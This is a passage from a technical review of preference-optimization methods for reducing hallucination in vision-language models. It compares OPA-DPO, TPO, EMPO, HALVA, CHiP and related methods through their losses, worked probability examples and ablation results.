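The detector was essential. Without it, the hallucination rates were 42.1% on Object HalBench and 32.4% on AMBER, only about 4 points below those of LLaVA-1.5 before HSA-DPO training. The rewriter presumably had to find the errors unaided, and a LLaVA model that mistakenly detects a kettle on the stove is unlikely to correct a sentence that mentions one. Most of what the model learns from HSA-DPO seems to come from the larger detector and, through it, from GPT-4 and the people who annotated Visual Genome.

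Despite the lower coverage, the answers improved on one measure of usefulness, the overall LLaVA-Bench score, which rose from 72.5 to 80.5, compared with 79.3 for plain DPO. Xiao and colleagues also used the detector to build 6,000 pairs for Qwen-VL-Chat, which then also hallucinated less, so the detector is not limited to LLaVA's mistakes.

### Relations and actions

AMBER's yes-or-no questions separate six kinds of error: existence, attribute, state, number, action and relation. HSA-DPO improved on LLaVA-1.5 in all six, but its results on relations and actions were weak. One likely reason is that the detector's labels have no category for actions. Another is that a relation such as "the cat is on the windowsill" requires a model to recognize two objects and also judge how they are arranged.

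Other methods have had similar trouble. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) reports that a different sentence-level method raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's F1 score from 78.5 to 86.1 for existence and from 74.2 to 81.6 for number, but only from 82.2 to 82.6 for actions. The score for relations rose from 44.9 to 51.5 but was still by far the lowest. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.7 on relations without the method, so the difficulty of the questions alone doesn't explain the larger model's low score.

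Xu and colleagues tested whether the type of error in the training data matters by training LLaVA-1.5 on 1,000 examples of one type at a time. Training on action errors reduced the share of captions with a false object from 47.3% to 43.0%, and training on object errors reduced it to 36.7%. That measure counts only objects, which favors training on object errors. On AMBER's yes-or-no questions, which also cover actions and relations, the overall F1 score rose by almost the same amount, from 75.6 to 77.1 with action errors and to 77.3 with object errors.

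## OPA-DPO: when the model would not have written the correction itself

A correction can be true and still use wording that the model in training would almost never produce. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO cannot teach such corrections, and that this limits RLHF-V, HSA-DPO and similar systems. Their method, on-policy alignment (OPA-DPO), fine-tunes the model on the corrected responses before running DPO. With this extra step, 11.6% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses on AMBER contained a hallucination, compared with 22.6% without it. The theory is weaker than this result, because it applies to text to which the model gives almost no probability, and a small edit is usually not that unlikely.

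### The argument from KL divergence

The objective behind DPO rewards good responses and charges $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence from the reference model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

If training gives a response some fixed probability while the reference model's probability for it approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit and outweighs any finite reward. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model can "never" learn a strictly off-policy response under this objective. On their project page, they extend the point to minor corrections, which they say often have an extremely low probability too.

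The OPA-DPO paper gives a second argument, based on the size of DPO's updates. DPO multiplies each pair's update by $\sigma(-\beta[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)])$, which is 0.5 at the start. If the preferred response is very unlikely, one update can make it many times more likely and still leave it very unlikely. $\Delta(y_w)$ is then large, so the multiplier drops towards zero and learning stops before the model writes the correction.

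Both arguments hold in the limit where the correction has zero probability, but a language model gives every token a probability above zero. The divergence also grows only with the logarithm of a word's rarity. In the kitchen example, training on a correction raised the model's probability of "one" cat from 0.20 to 0.53, a divergence of 0.32. If the corrector had instead written a word with a probability of one in a million, raising it to 0.53 would produce a divergence of 6.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in OPA-DPO, the penalty is 0.66 units of reward, which is large but not prohibitive.

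In the exact solution of the objective, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies a response's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. That would raise a one-in-a-million response to about 2%. With $\beta = 0.5$, as in RLHF-V, the factor is only 7.4, which would raise the same response to about 7 in a million. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* argues from this solution that a bounded factor cannot make a response likely if its probability starts close to zero.

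The argument about update size depends mainly on how many rare words a correction contains. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising one word's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand lowers the multiplier from 0.5 to 0.33, so training continues. If the correction contains ten such words, the same rise in each lowers the multiplier to 0.001, and learning practically stops while every word is still at one in a thousand. The objection should therefore apply much more to rewritten sentences than to corrected counts.

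Any long response has a tiny probability, so it is more useful to compare the correction's probability with the original's. If the only change is from "two" (probability 0.50) to "one" (0.20), and the rest of the response is equally likely after either word, the corrected response is 40% as likely as the original, and it would be odd to call one on-policy and the other off-policy.

### Evidence for and against "never"

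DPO also enforces the KL limit less strictly than its objective suggests. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that a model trained with DPO can have infinite KL divergence from its reference model, because the loss controls the divergence only on the responses in its training data. DPO can even favor responses that the reference model would never write, although the exact solution of its objective would give them zero probability. Reinforcement learning gives a stronger guarantee because it measures the divergence on text that the model produces during training.

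*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data* gives a proof that the leading hallucination stays dominant after off-policy training, but the proof compares the hallucinated word only with words other than the training target. In the kitchen example, it shows that training on "one" leaves "two" ahead of "three", but not that "one" stays behind "two", which is what matters for a correction. The proof also models training on the preferred word alone, whereas DPO trains against the rejected word as well.

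The same paper has a more persuasive experiment in favor of on-policy text. After training with LLaVA-1.5-7B's own responses as the preferred ones, 13.7% of the model's responses on Object HalBench contained a hallucination, compared with 24.3% when the preferred responses were ground-truth answers from existing datasets. But a ground-truth answer is a complete response by another author, so this result is weak evidence about small edits.

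*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) suggests, by contrast, that a text-only model can learn from another model's wording. GPT-4 Turbo revised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 32,000 prompts. Training Llama on pairs of original and revised answers worked better than training it on pairs of its own answers that GPT-4 Turbo had compared. The revisions were not especially light, since an answer and its revision shared on average only 43% of their combined set of tokens. However, GPT-4 Turbo's style may not have been very different from Llama's. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), also on text models, reports that the kind of preference data DPO needs changes during training.

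### Measurements on 200 heavily revised responses

Yang and colleagues tested their claim on 200 responses that GPT-4V had revised substantially. They measured the average log-probability per token under several models. Ordinary DPO hardly changed the distribution of these averages, while OPA-DPO raised it clearly. They also measured the average KL divergence per token between the models:

| Models compared | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
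|---|---|---|
| DPO alone, against the starting model | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| First fine-tuning, against the starting model | 0.276 | 0.174 |
| OPA-DPO, against the fine-tuned model | 0.025 | 0.036 |
| OPA-DPO, against the starting model | 0.371 | 0.261 |

DPO moved the model only slightly in both cases, and most of the distance came from the first fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that DPO alone cannot close the gap between the model and the revised text, but the learning rates could also explain it. They used a rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for fine-tuning and $1 \times 10^{-6}$, twenty times lower, for DPO. If the run with DPO alone also used the lower rate, the model may have moved little because the updates were small. Repeating that run at a higher rate would be an easy way to check.

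The log-probabilities are weak evidence as well. Fine-tuning on revised responses raises their log-probability by design, and the 200 responses came from the GPT-4V data. An average over all tokens also hides changes in a few of them. If a revision changes 10 of 80 tokens and training makes each of those 10 about 2.7 times as likely, the average rises by only 0.125. DPO also doesn't need to make the preferred response more likely, since it can make the rejected one less likely instead. DPO alone cut the hallucination rate on AMBER by about a third, so the model learned something from these pairs. Because Yang and colleagues chose heavily revised responses, their measurements don't show how well DPO learns small edits.

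### From GPT-4V's revisions to a trained model

The training data consists of 4,800 examples from the dataset of RLAIF-V, an earlier system that trains on an AI judge's comparisons of whole responses. Each example has an image, a prompt and a preferred response, which Yang and colleagues treat as the ground truth although a model wrote it.

The model being trained first writes its own response to each prompt. GPT-4V then receives the image, the prompt and both responses. It scores each sentence of the model's response from 1 (completely wrong or irrelevant) to 4 (accurate), classifies any error as a misreading of the image or a mistake in language, and rewrites faulty sentences with as few changes as possible. It may also add missing essential information.

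In one published example, the model wrote four sentences about a man playing a video game. GPT-4V left two unchanged, replaced a potted plant with a vase of flowers in the third, and specified in the fourth that the vase held flowers. It also added a sentence about a Christmas tree and other decorations. Replacing the plant is a typical small correction, but the added sentence is longer, and the model might well not have written it. Yang and colleagues also point out hallucinations in GPT-4V's feedback on this image.

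The next step, which gives the method its name, is to fine-tune the model for two epochs on the revised responses and the dataset's preferred responses, using ordinary next-token prediction. The researchers use LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. The fine-tuned model becomes both the starting point and the reference model for DPO. If fine-tuning raises the probability of the one-in-a-million word to 0.05, raising it further to 0.53 produces a divergence of 0.9 units from the reference model instead of 6.6. The finished model still ends up far from the original one, but DPO no longer penalizes the part of that distance covered by fine-tuning.

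The DPO stage adds up three losses. Let $y_o$ be the model's original response, $y_r$ GPT-4V's revision and $y_d$ the dataset's preferred response, and measure $\Delta$ from the fine-tuned model. The first loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{text}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y_d)-\Delta(y_o)]\big) + \log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta_W(y_r)-\Delta_W(y_o)]\big)\Big],$$

$$\Delta_W(y)=\sum_i W_i\,\delta_i.$$

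The weight $W_i$ depends on GPT-4V's score for the sentence that contains token $i$. Unlike DDPO's loss, this loss does not divide by the total weight. A change in length therefore does not cause the loss to raise or lower the probabilities of the shared words before the first edit, as long as each shared sentence has the same weight in both copies.

Yang and colleagues write that the weights should focus training on the errors, as in RLHF-V. But the weights in their appendix fall as the errors get worse, from 2.5 for an accurate sentence to 2.0 for a minor error, 1.5 for a major error and 1.0 for a completely wrong sentence. This may be a misprint, so it is worth checking the values in the released code before reproducing the method.

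The second loss uses distorted images, an idea from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 comparisons with all the images removed, and it scored about as well on MMHal-Bench as it did after training with the images. DPO can evidently learn preferences about text alone. From correction pairs, for instance, a model might learn to prefer smaller numbers or vaguer nouns without looking more closely at the picture. OPA-DPO therefore also trains on pairs in which the text is the same and the image differs:

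$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y \mid v)-\Delta(y \mid v')]\big)\Big],$$

where $v'$ is the image with 30% of its pixels masked. The loss applies to both $y_d$ and $y_r$. In $y_r$, sentences that GPT-4V marked as misreadings of the image get three times the normal weight.

The third loss is the anchor, which pushes up the preferred responses directly:

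$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y_d)-\delta\big)+\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y_r)-\delta\big)\Big].$$

The threshold $\delta$ is 0. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{text}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}}$.

### How much each stage adds

The table shows the share of responses with a hallucination on AMBER and Object HalBench, and the coverage on AMBER.

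| Model | Training | AMBER (%) | Object HalBench (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 34.7 | 55.7 | 51.6 |
| | Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 28.0 | 52.8 |
| | DPO only | 22.6 | 23.0 | 48.0 |
| | Both | 11.6 | 13.0 | 47.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 31.8 | 51.0 | 51.9 |
| | Fine-tuning only | 21.4 | 31.3 | 54.1 |
| | DPO only | 27.5 | 32.7 | 50.4 |
| | Both | 12.8 | 16.3 | 48.3 |

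The benefit of the first fine-tuning is far beyond what chance would explain. In the smaller model, it also can't come from saying less, because coverage is nearly the same with and without it (47.9% and 48.0%). Fine-tuning alone, using the revised responses as plain training examples with no preference loss, even raised coverage while cutting hallucination by about a third.

It is less clear that fine-tuning helps by making DPO more effective. In the 7-billion-parameter model, DPO lowered the AMBER rate by 12.1 points without fine-tuning and by 11.6 points after it, so the gains from the two stages roughly added up. On Object HalBench, DPO removed 59% of the errors without fine-tuning and 54% after it. The 13-billion-parameter model fits this explanation better, since DPO lowered its AMBER rate by 4.3 points without fine-tuning and by 8.6 points after it. Fine-tuning may help partly because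 it gives the model more training on good descriptions.

Yang and colleagues also removed parts of the DPO stage while keeping the first fine-tuning. They counted how often the models kept repeating a sentence or phrase without ending the response.

| Version | AMBER, 7B / 13B (%) | Coverage, 7B / 13B (%) | Repetition, 7B / 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full OPA-DPO | 11.6 / 12.8 | 47.9 / 48.3 | 0.6 / 0.8 |
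| No error or image weights | 12.6 / 14.6 | 46.2 / 48.8 | 0.4 / 0.9 |
| No anchor | 13.2 / 13.5 | 45.6 / 48.5 | 6.7 / 4.6 |
| No distorted images | 15.4 / 16.9 | 50.7 / 53.1 | 15.7 / 17.1 |
| Neither anchor nor distorted images | 16.2 / 16.7 | 50.4 / 52.9 | 15.1 / 15.9 |

Removing the weights raised the hallucination rate on AMBER by 1.0 point in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger one. These differences are 0.7 and 1.2 standard errors if we treat the two sets of responses as independent. Scores on Object HalBench also got worse in both models, by 4.0 and 2.0 points, so the weights may have a small real benefit. But the experiment removed both kinds of weight at once, so we can't tell which one helps. As in RLHF-V and HSA-DPO, weighting matters much less than the rest of the method. Leaving out the first fine-tuning raised the AMBER rate by 11.0 and 14.7 points.

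Distorted images had a larger effect, but they lowered coverage as well as hallucination. Raising the coefficient of the image loss from 0.2 to 1.0 in the 7-billion-parameter model cut its AMBER rate to 9.3% and its coverage to 43.5%, and 20.8% of its responses became repetitive. Repetition increases both when this loss is absent and when it is too strong, and Yang and colleagues don't explain why.

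With just 600 examples, a model trained with OPA-DPO hallucinated less than most of the systems in the comparison. More data hardly improved the fine-tuned model, but it helped the DPO stage considerably. According to Microsoft Research's blog post *OPA-DPO*, training on 2,400 examples also lowered the response-level hallucination rate of LLaVA-OneVision, a newer model, by 43%.

### Caution and lost detail

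The full method lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage from 51.6% to 47.9%. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data* lists nearly the same hallucination rate for this model, 11.4%, but lower coverage, 45.5%. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects, the model answered "yes" less often. Its precision rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, but its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model has become somewhat conservative.

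They add that the omitted details are often not central to the image, and some of their examples support this. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, the finished model left out the room and the position of her hand. But in another photograph, a man sits on some steps looking at his phone, which is the main thing he is doing. The finished model described the steps, his sweatshirt and his backpack but left out the phone. The fine-tuned model had mentioned it before the DPO stage.

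The loss of detail may matter more for stronger models. In a 2026 test by Long and colleagues, OPA-DPO lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's combined score for accuracy and coverage on AMBER from 76.5 to 67.8.

### Why the preferred response can become less likely

DPO's loss can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The probability that the preferred response loses goes to other text, which is benign if that text is about as good and catastrophic if it is much worse. In one experiment, they trained OLMo-1B, a small text model, on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

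The cause is how a model scores tokens. It summarizes the text so far in a hidden vector and scores each token by taking the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. To widen the gap between two tokens' scores, training moves the hidden vector along the difference between their vectors. If the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels in the difference, and a third token's vector may lie further in the direction of that difference than either of them.

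As a simplified example, suppose the vectors for "no", "one", "two" and "three" differ only by their position on a line. A correction from "two cats" to "one cat" pushes the hidden vector towards smaller numbers, which favors "no cats" even more than "one cat". The table starts from the earlier probabilities, with the remaining 0.05 assigned to "no".

| Increase in the score gap between "one" and "two" | "no" | "one" | "two" | "three" |
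|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The correct word's probability rises at first and then falls, even though the training loss decreases at every step. Number corrections in a real model need not behave this way, because token vectors differ in many directions and change during training. But the example shows how training on a correct preference can overshoot.

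Near-identical pairs have a further weakness. In plain DPO, the probabilities of the words before the first edit cancel, so nothing in the loss stops those words from becoming less likely as the model's shared parameters change. Training can even push down the probability of shared words after the edit. Suppose "one cat" is the correction for "two cats", and "asleep" has a probability of 0.6 after "one cat" and 0.5 after "two cats". A small increase in the word's score raises its log-probability by that increase times one minus its probability, which is 0.4 times the increase after "one cat" and 0.5 times after "two cats". If training can only move both scores together, it has to lower them to widen the gap in favor of the correction. This makes "asleep" less likely in both sentences, even though the cat is asleep.

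The pressure reverses if the word is more likely after the error than after the correction. This should often happen in correction pairs, because the model wrote the later words to follow its own error. Pairs made by inserting errors into a good response should be more at risk from the original pressure, because their later words were written to follow the correct text.

Pal and colleagues, who introduced DPO-Positive in 2024, suggested that a small edit distance between two responses causes displacement. Razin and colleagues tested this on three text models and two general preference datasets, training on groups of 512 pairs with different degrees of similarity. Edit distance did not predict how far the probability of the preferred responses fell. But people and models usually write the responses in such datasets separately, so few of those pairs would be as similar as an original and its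 correction. A small edit distance could still cause displacement in correction pairs.

A measure based on hidden vectors did predict the fall. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors over the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

$$\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2 = \langle H_w,\; H_l - H_w\rangle.$$

Preferred responses lost more probability when the score was higher. When a correction replaces words with the same number of other words, $H_l - H_w$ is small and the score is near zero. When it deletes words, $H_l$ contains extra vectors, which mostly point in a similar direction to the rest and so make the score positive. By this measure, deletions should cause more displacement than replacements or additions.

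Displacement isn't always harmful. Song and colleagues show that making both responses less likely can be desirable when both are mediocre and the model generalizes from the pair to a better one. But when Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For most prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so training had made one refusal less likely to favor another.

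The best remedy in that experiment was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the most distinct responses. This conflicts with the advice of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues to make the two responses in a pair differ as little as possible, so that the model can tell what made one better. For span-level correction, filtering out pairs with similar responses would discard most of the data. The alternative is to keep those pairs and change the loss.

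### How anchors help

According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Pal and colleagues add a term to the DPO loss that keeps log-likelihoods high for pairs with small edits. OPA-DPO's anchor, taken from mDPO, has the same purpose. It has the same form as the loss that M-HalDetect's FDPO applies to accurate segments, but covers the whole preferred response, so it also raises the likelihood of "A woman slices bread at a wooden table", which plain DPO ignores.

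The anchor steadily pushes the reward of the preferred response up, though Wang, Zhou and colleagues describe it as forcing that reward to be positive. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, the push has a strength of 0.62 when the response's log-probability has fallen by 5, 0.5 when it has not changed and 0.38 when it has risen by 5. The preferred response can still lose probability if the other losses push harder. *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same threshold of 0 for models that describe sounds.

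In OPA-DPO, the anchor mainly prevented repetition. Without it, the share of repetitive responses rose from 0.6% to 6.7% in the smaller model and from 0.8% to 4.6% in the larger one, while hallucination rose by only 1.6 and 0.7 points. A plausible reason is that both copies in a correction pair end with the same end-of-response token, so comparing them does little to keep that token likely. The anchor raises its probability along with that of the other tokens in the response.

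Raising the probability of the preferred response helps only if that response is better than what the model would write anyway. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose two versions of their loss. One raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The other, for models that already write better than their training data, lowers both but lowers the rejected one more. For example, RLHF-V's data contains corrected responses from Muffin, and an anchor on them would teach a stronger model the corrections but also Muffin's brief descriptions.

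## Methods that choose which tokens to weight without human marks

DDPO gives extra weight to the tokens that an annotator corrected. Several later methods choose tokens automatically, for example by measuring how much each one depends on the image or by comparing the two responses in a pair. When researchers removed only the token weights and kept the same training pairs, hallucination rates usually rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could often be due to chance. Losses that train a model to rely on the image made a larger difference than the token weights did.

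### Scoring tokens by their dependence on the image

Gu and colleagues object to DDPO's fixed weight because corrected tokens differ in how much they depend on the image. Their method, Token Preference Optimization (TPO), gives each token its own score without using the annotators' marks. It still trains on about 5,000 human correction pairs from RLHF-V.

TPO runs the model on each response twice, once with the image $v$ and once with a noisy copy $v'$, which keeps the general layout of the picture but hides its details. A token's score is the difference between the raw scores $z$ that the model gives it, before turning them into probabilities:

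$$s_i = z(y_i \mid x, v, y_{<i}) - z(y_i \mid x, v', y_{<i}).$$

A high $s_i$ means that the token loses much of its support when noise hides the details. TPO converts this into a reward,

$$c_i = \begin{cases} 0.5 + \sigma(s_i) & \text{in the preferred response,} \\ 1.5 - \sigma(s_i) & \text{in the rejected response,} \end{cases}$$

which equals 1 if the noise makes no difference. The method then multiplies each token's probability by its reward, under both the model in training and the reference model. The quantity that enters the DPO loss becomes

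$$\Delta_{\mathrm{TPO}}(y) = \sum_i \Big(\delta_i + \log \frac{c_i^{\theta}}{c_i^{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big).$$

(The paper's final formula has a plus sign between the preferred and rejected responses, but its derivation requires a minus.)

Suppose the model gives "saucepan" a raw score of 14.00 with the clear kitchen photograph and 12.17 with the noisy one, so that $s = 1.83$. Gu and colleagues scored MMHal-Bench's reference answers with LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that $s$ averaged 1.83 for nouns and adjectives and 0.90 for other tokens. After training, these averages rose to 5.72 and 4.87. The table applies the averages to words in the kitchen pair.

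| Token | Response | Reward before training | Reward after training | Added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "saucepan" | preferred | 1.36 | 1.50 | 0.09 |
| "kettle" | rejected | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| "with" | preferred | 1.21 | 1.49 | 0.21 |
| "with" | rejected | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

The bonus for "saucepan" has the same effect on the loss as making the word 10% more likely. But "with" adds 0.65 over the two responses, about twice as much as "saucepan" and "kettle" together. The nouns already depended on the image, so their rewards had less room to change before reaching the limit.

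Unlike DDPO, TPO therefore still counts each $\delta_i$ once, and the bonus separately rewards reliance on the image. The bonus applies to shared words, which make up most of a correction pair, as well as to corrected ones. It also applies to wrong words, since the loss falls when "kettle" becomes more dependent on the image.

Using raw scores is a weakness because a model could raise $s_i$ without changing what it writes, since adding the same constant to every token's raw score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The averages rose by 3.9 for nouns and adjectives and by 4.0 for other tokens, so some of the increase may be this kind of general shift. Taking the difference between log-probabilities would avoid the problem.

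The comparison with a noisy image seems to help, however. When Gu and colleagues added no noise, the F1 score on AMBER's yes-or-no questions was 82.6, close to plain DPO's 82.1, and the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate was 58.3%, the same as with DPO. With the usual noise, the F1 score rose to 85.0 and the hallucination rate fell to 51.0%. Reversing the rewards, so that training discouraged reliance on the image, raised the MMHal-Bench rate to 64.6%, above the untrained model's 61.5%.

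The extra pass through the model lengthened training from 84 to 117 minutes. TPO's AMBER F1 was only 75.3 with 1,000 pairs but rose to 83.4 with 3,000, higher than DPO's score with 5,000.

### Weighting the names of objects

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, give extra weight to entities, which are mostly objects. In their method, EMPO, GPT-4o mini identifies the entities in a prompt and response. An image generator then removes or replaces 30% of them in the picture, which produces a worse image for the same text. The tokens for the selected entities form the set $y_e$ in a weighted score:

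$$\log \pi(y \mid v, x) = (1-\alpha)\sum_{y_i \notin y_e} \log p(y_i \mid v, x, y_{<i}) + \alpha \sum_{y_i \in y_e} \log p(y_i \mid v, x, y_{<i}).$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$, an entity token counts 2.3 times as much as a non-entity token. The score has no normalizer, so it avoids DDPO's side effect when a correction changes a response's length. EMPO uses the score in three DPO losses, which compare responses, images and prompts, respectively.

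Its best results came from a set of about 81,000 entries built from RLAIF-V's whole-response comparisons. Little of the text in such pairs cancels, so token weights can have more effect than in correction pairs. But entities can get extra weight even when they are correct. In the comparison of kitchen responses A and B, "woman" and "cat" could get extra weight in both, although the woman is real and only the number of cats is wrong.

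### Changing the picture to fit the error

In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) edit the photograph as well as the text. For the kitchen photograph, their method, In-Context Visual Contrastive Optimization (IC-VCO), might add a second cat to the windowsill and change "one cat" to "two cats" in the response. Each response is then right for one picture and wrong for the other, so the model can't reduce its loss just by preferring smaller numbers.

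An AI model plans each edit and rewrites the response, an image editor changes the picture, and an AI model checks the result. Deng and colleagues made 19,453 samples this way, of which only 828 concern relations between objects. Comparing the two responses yields a mask $M$ over the edited words. For training with a single image, the method counts only those words:

$$\Delta_M(y) = \sum_{i \in M} \delta_i.$$

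This gives every unedited word a weight of zero, which is more extreme than DDPO's weighting. In another part of the loss, the model receives both pictures with an instruction such as "respond based on the first image", and all the words count toward the loss.

Showing both pictures together also addresses a theoretical problem with image losses such as OPA-DPO's. The term $Z$ from DPO's derivation depends on the image and the prompt, so it does not cancel when the loss compares the same response under two different images. OPA-DPO and similar methods leave the remaining $Z$ terms out of the loss. In IC-VCO, the preferred and rejected responses have the same input, so $Z$ cancels exactly.

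### HALVA's loss for each phrase

Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*, inserted errors into correct responses, so they knew where each error was. Gemini Vision Pro, a Google model, generated the correct responses from Visual Genome images and their annotations. The researchers then replaced phrases with plausible wrong ones, such as "white shirt" with "black dress". They chose replacements that often occur together with the original items in photographs or that a language model suggested. The resulting 21,500 pairs of correct and altered responses include some for yes-or-no questions.

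Let $P(c_i)$ be the model's probability for the $i$-th correct phrase and $P(h_i)$ its probability for the hallucinated replacement, each given the preceding text in its own response. For $N$ such phrases, the alignment loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_a = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{P(c_i)}{P(c_i)+P(h_i)} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(\log P(c_i)-\log P(h_i)\big).$$

The second form shows that this is a DPO-style loss for each phrase, with $\beta = 1$ and no reference model. Without the reference model, HALVA makes larger updates for mistakes that the model is likely to make. If the model gives "one" cat a probability of 0.20 and "two" 0.50, the loss is 1.25 and the update has a multiplier of 0.71. If it gives "one" 0.60 and "two" 0.10, the loss is 0.15 and the multiplier is 0.14. DPO would start both cases with a loss of 0.69 and a multiplier of 0.5.

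The disadvantage is that longer phrases tend to have lower probabilities. "Small steel saucepan" may score lower than "kettle" only because it has more words, and there is no reference model to correct for that.

The loss doesn't directly restrain changes to the rest of the response, so HALVA adds a KL penalty. The penalty compares the model's probabilities with those of its starting version at every token of a set of correct responses. Sarkar and colleagues argue that hallucinations usually occur in a few words, and that losses over whole responses unnecessarily disturb the model's other abilities.

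The coverage results support this argument better than the hallucination rates. On AMBER, Sarkar and colleagues report that HALVA lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's response-level hallucination rate from 36.4% to 32.2% and raised its coverage from 51.0% to 53.0%. The 13B model's hallucination rate hardly changed, from 30.5% to 30.4%, though its F1 on the yes-or-no questions rose from 73.1 to 86.5. OPA-DPO reduced hallucination in descriptions far more but lowered coverage. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the phrase loss, because the systems also differ in their training data.

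### CHiP, trained on RLHF-V's corrections

In the case of CHiP, the loss and the data are easier to separate. Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, trained on the enlarged RLHF-V set of about 5,000 corrections and compared their method with plain DPO on the same pairs. They used LLaVA-1.6-7B and the version of Muffin tuned on VQAv2. CHiP adds three terms to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CHiP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{segment}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{token}}.$$

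The image term compares the preferred response given the original image with the same response given a noisy image. The segment term is close to DDPO. Fu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 3 for LLaVA and 1 for Muffin after comparing results on AMBER, which is also one of their test benchmarks.

CHiP treats a run of at least three tokens in the rejected response as changed if it does not occur in the corrected one. Taken literally, this rule marks more words than the annotator changed. For example, if the annotator replaces "two" with "one", both "with two cats" and "two cats asleep" count as changed, so their correct words also get extra weight.

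CHiP's token term adds up the KL divergence from the reference model at every position in each response, so it does not select tokens despite its name. The printed formula treats the divergence on the preferred response as a constant and subtracts the divergence on the rejected one. Minimizing this formula would therefore push the model further from the reference model on the rejected response. The sign in the code is worth checking before reproducing CHiP.

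Training with CHiP reduced hallucination much more than training with plain DPO. On AMBER, the share of LLaVA-1.6's descriptions with a hallucination fell from 48.6% to 38.9% with DPO and to 24.5% with CHiP. Coverage stayed at 61.0% with DPO but fell to 57.8% with CHiP, so some of the extra reduction may come from mentioning less. Fu and colleagues also had people compare the two models' answers to MMHal-Bench's 96 questions. People preferred the CHiP model's answer in 24% of the comparisons and the DPO model's in 12.5%, and the rest were ties.

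The ablations on LLaVA-1.6 show which terms matter. The table gives the share of responses with a hallucination.

| Loss | Object HalBench (%) | MMHal-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.0 | 43.8 |
| DPO and image | 9.8 | 41.7 |
| DPO, segment and token | 9.2 | 42.4 |
| DPO, image and token | 8.6 | 40.6 |
| DPO, image and segment | 6.1 | 40.8 |
| All four | 4.9 | 39.6 |

Removing the segment term from the full method adds about 11 responses with errors out of 300, a difference of 1.8 standard errors if we treat the samples as independent. Without the image term, the segment and token terms together produce only about six fewer responses with errors than DPO, or 0.7 standard errors. The segment term may work better alongside the image term, but these runs are too few and too small to establish that.

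The ablation also removes more than token weighting. The segment term covers every token in both responses, so dropping it removes a second, length-normalized DPO loss as well. A cleaner test would keep the segment term but weight all tokens equally. The size of the extra weight is unclear, because the paper uses the same symbol for the weight on changed tokens and for the token term's coefficient, which is 0.1. If both are 0.1, changed tokens count only 10% more than the rest.

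### What remains without the token term

In *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) also test versions of CHiP's segment and token terms. Their method adds training that makes a model prefer the same correct response more strongly when the relevant part of the image is clearer. They trained on 8,000 preference pairs, mostly without human marks of any kind, and found the important span in each pair by comparing the two responses.

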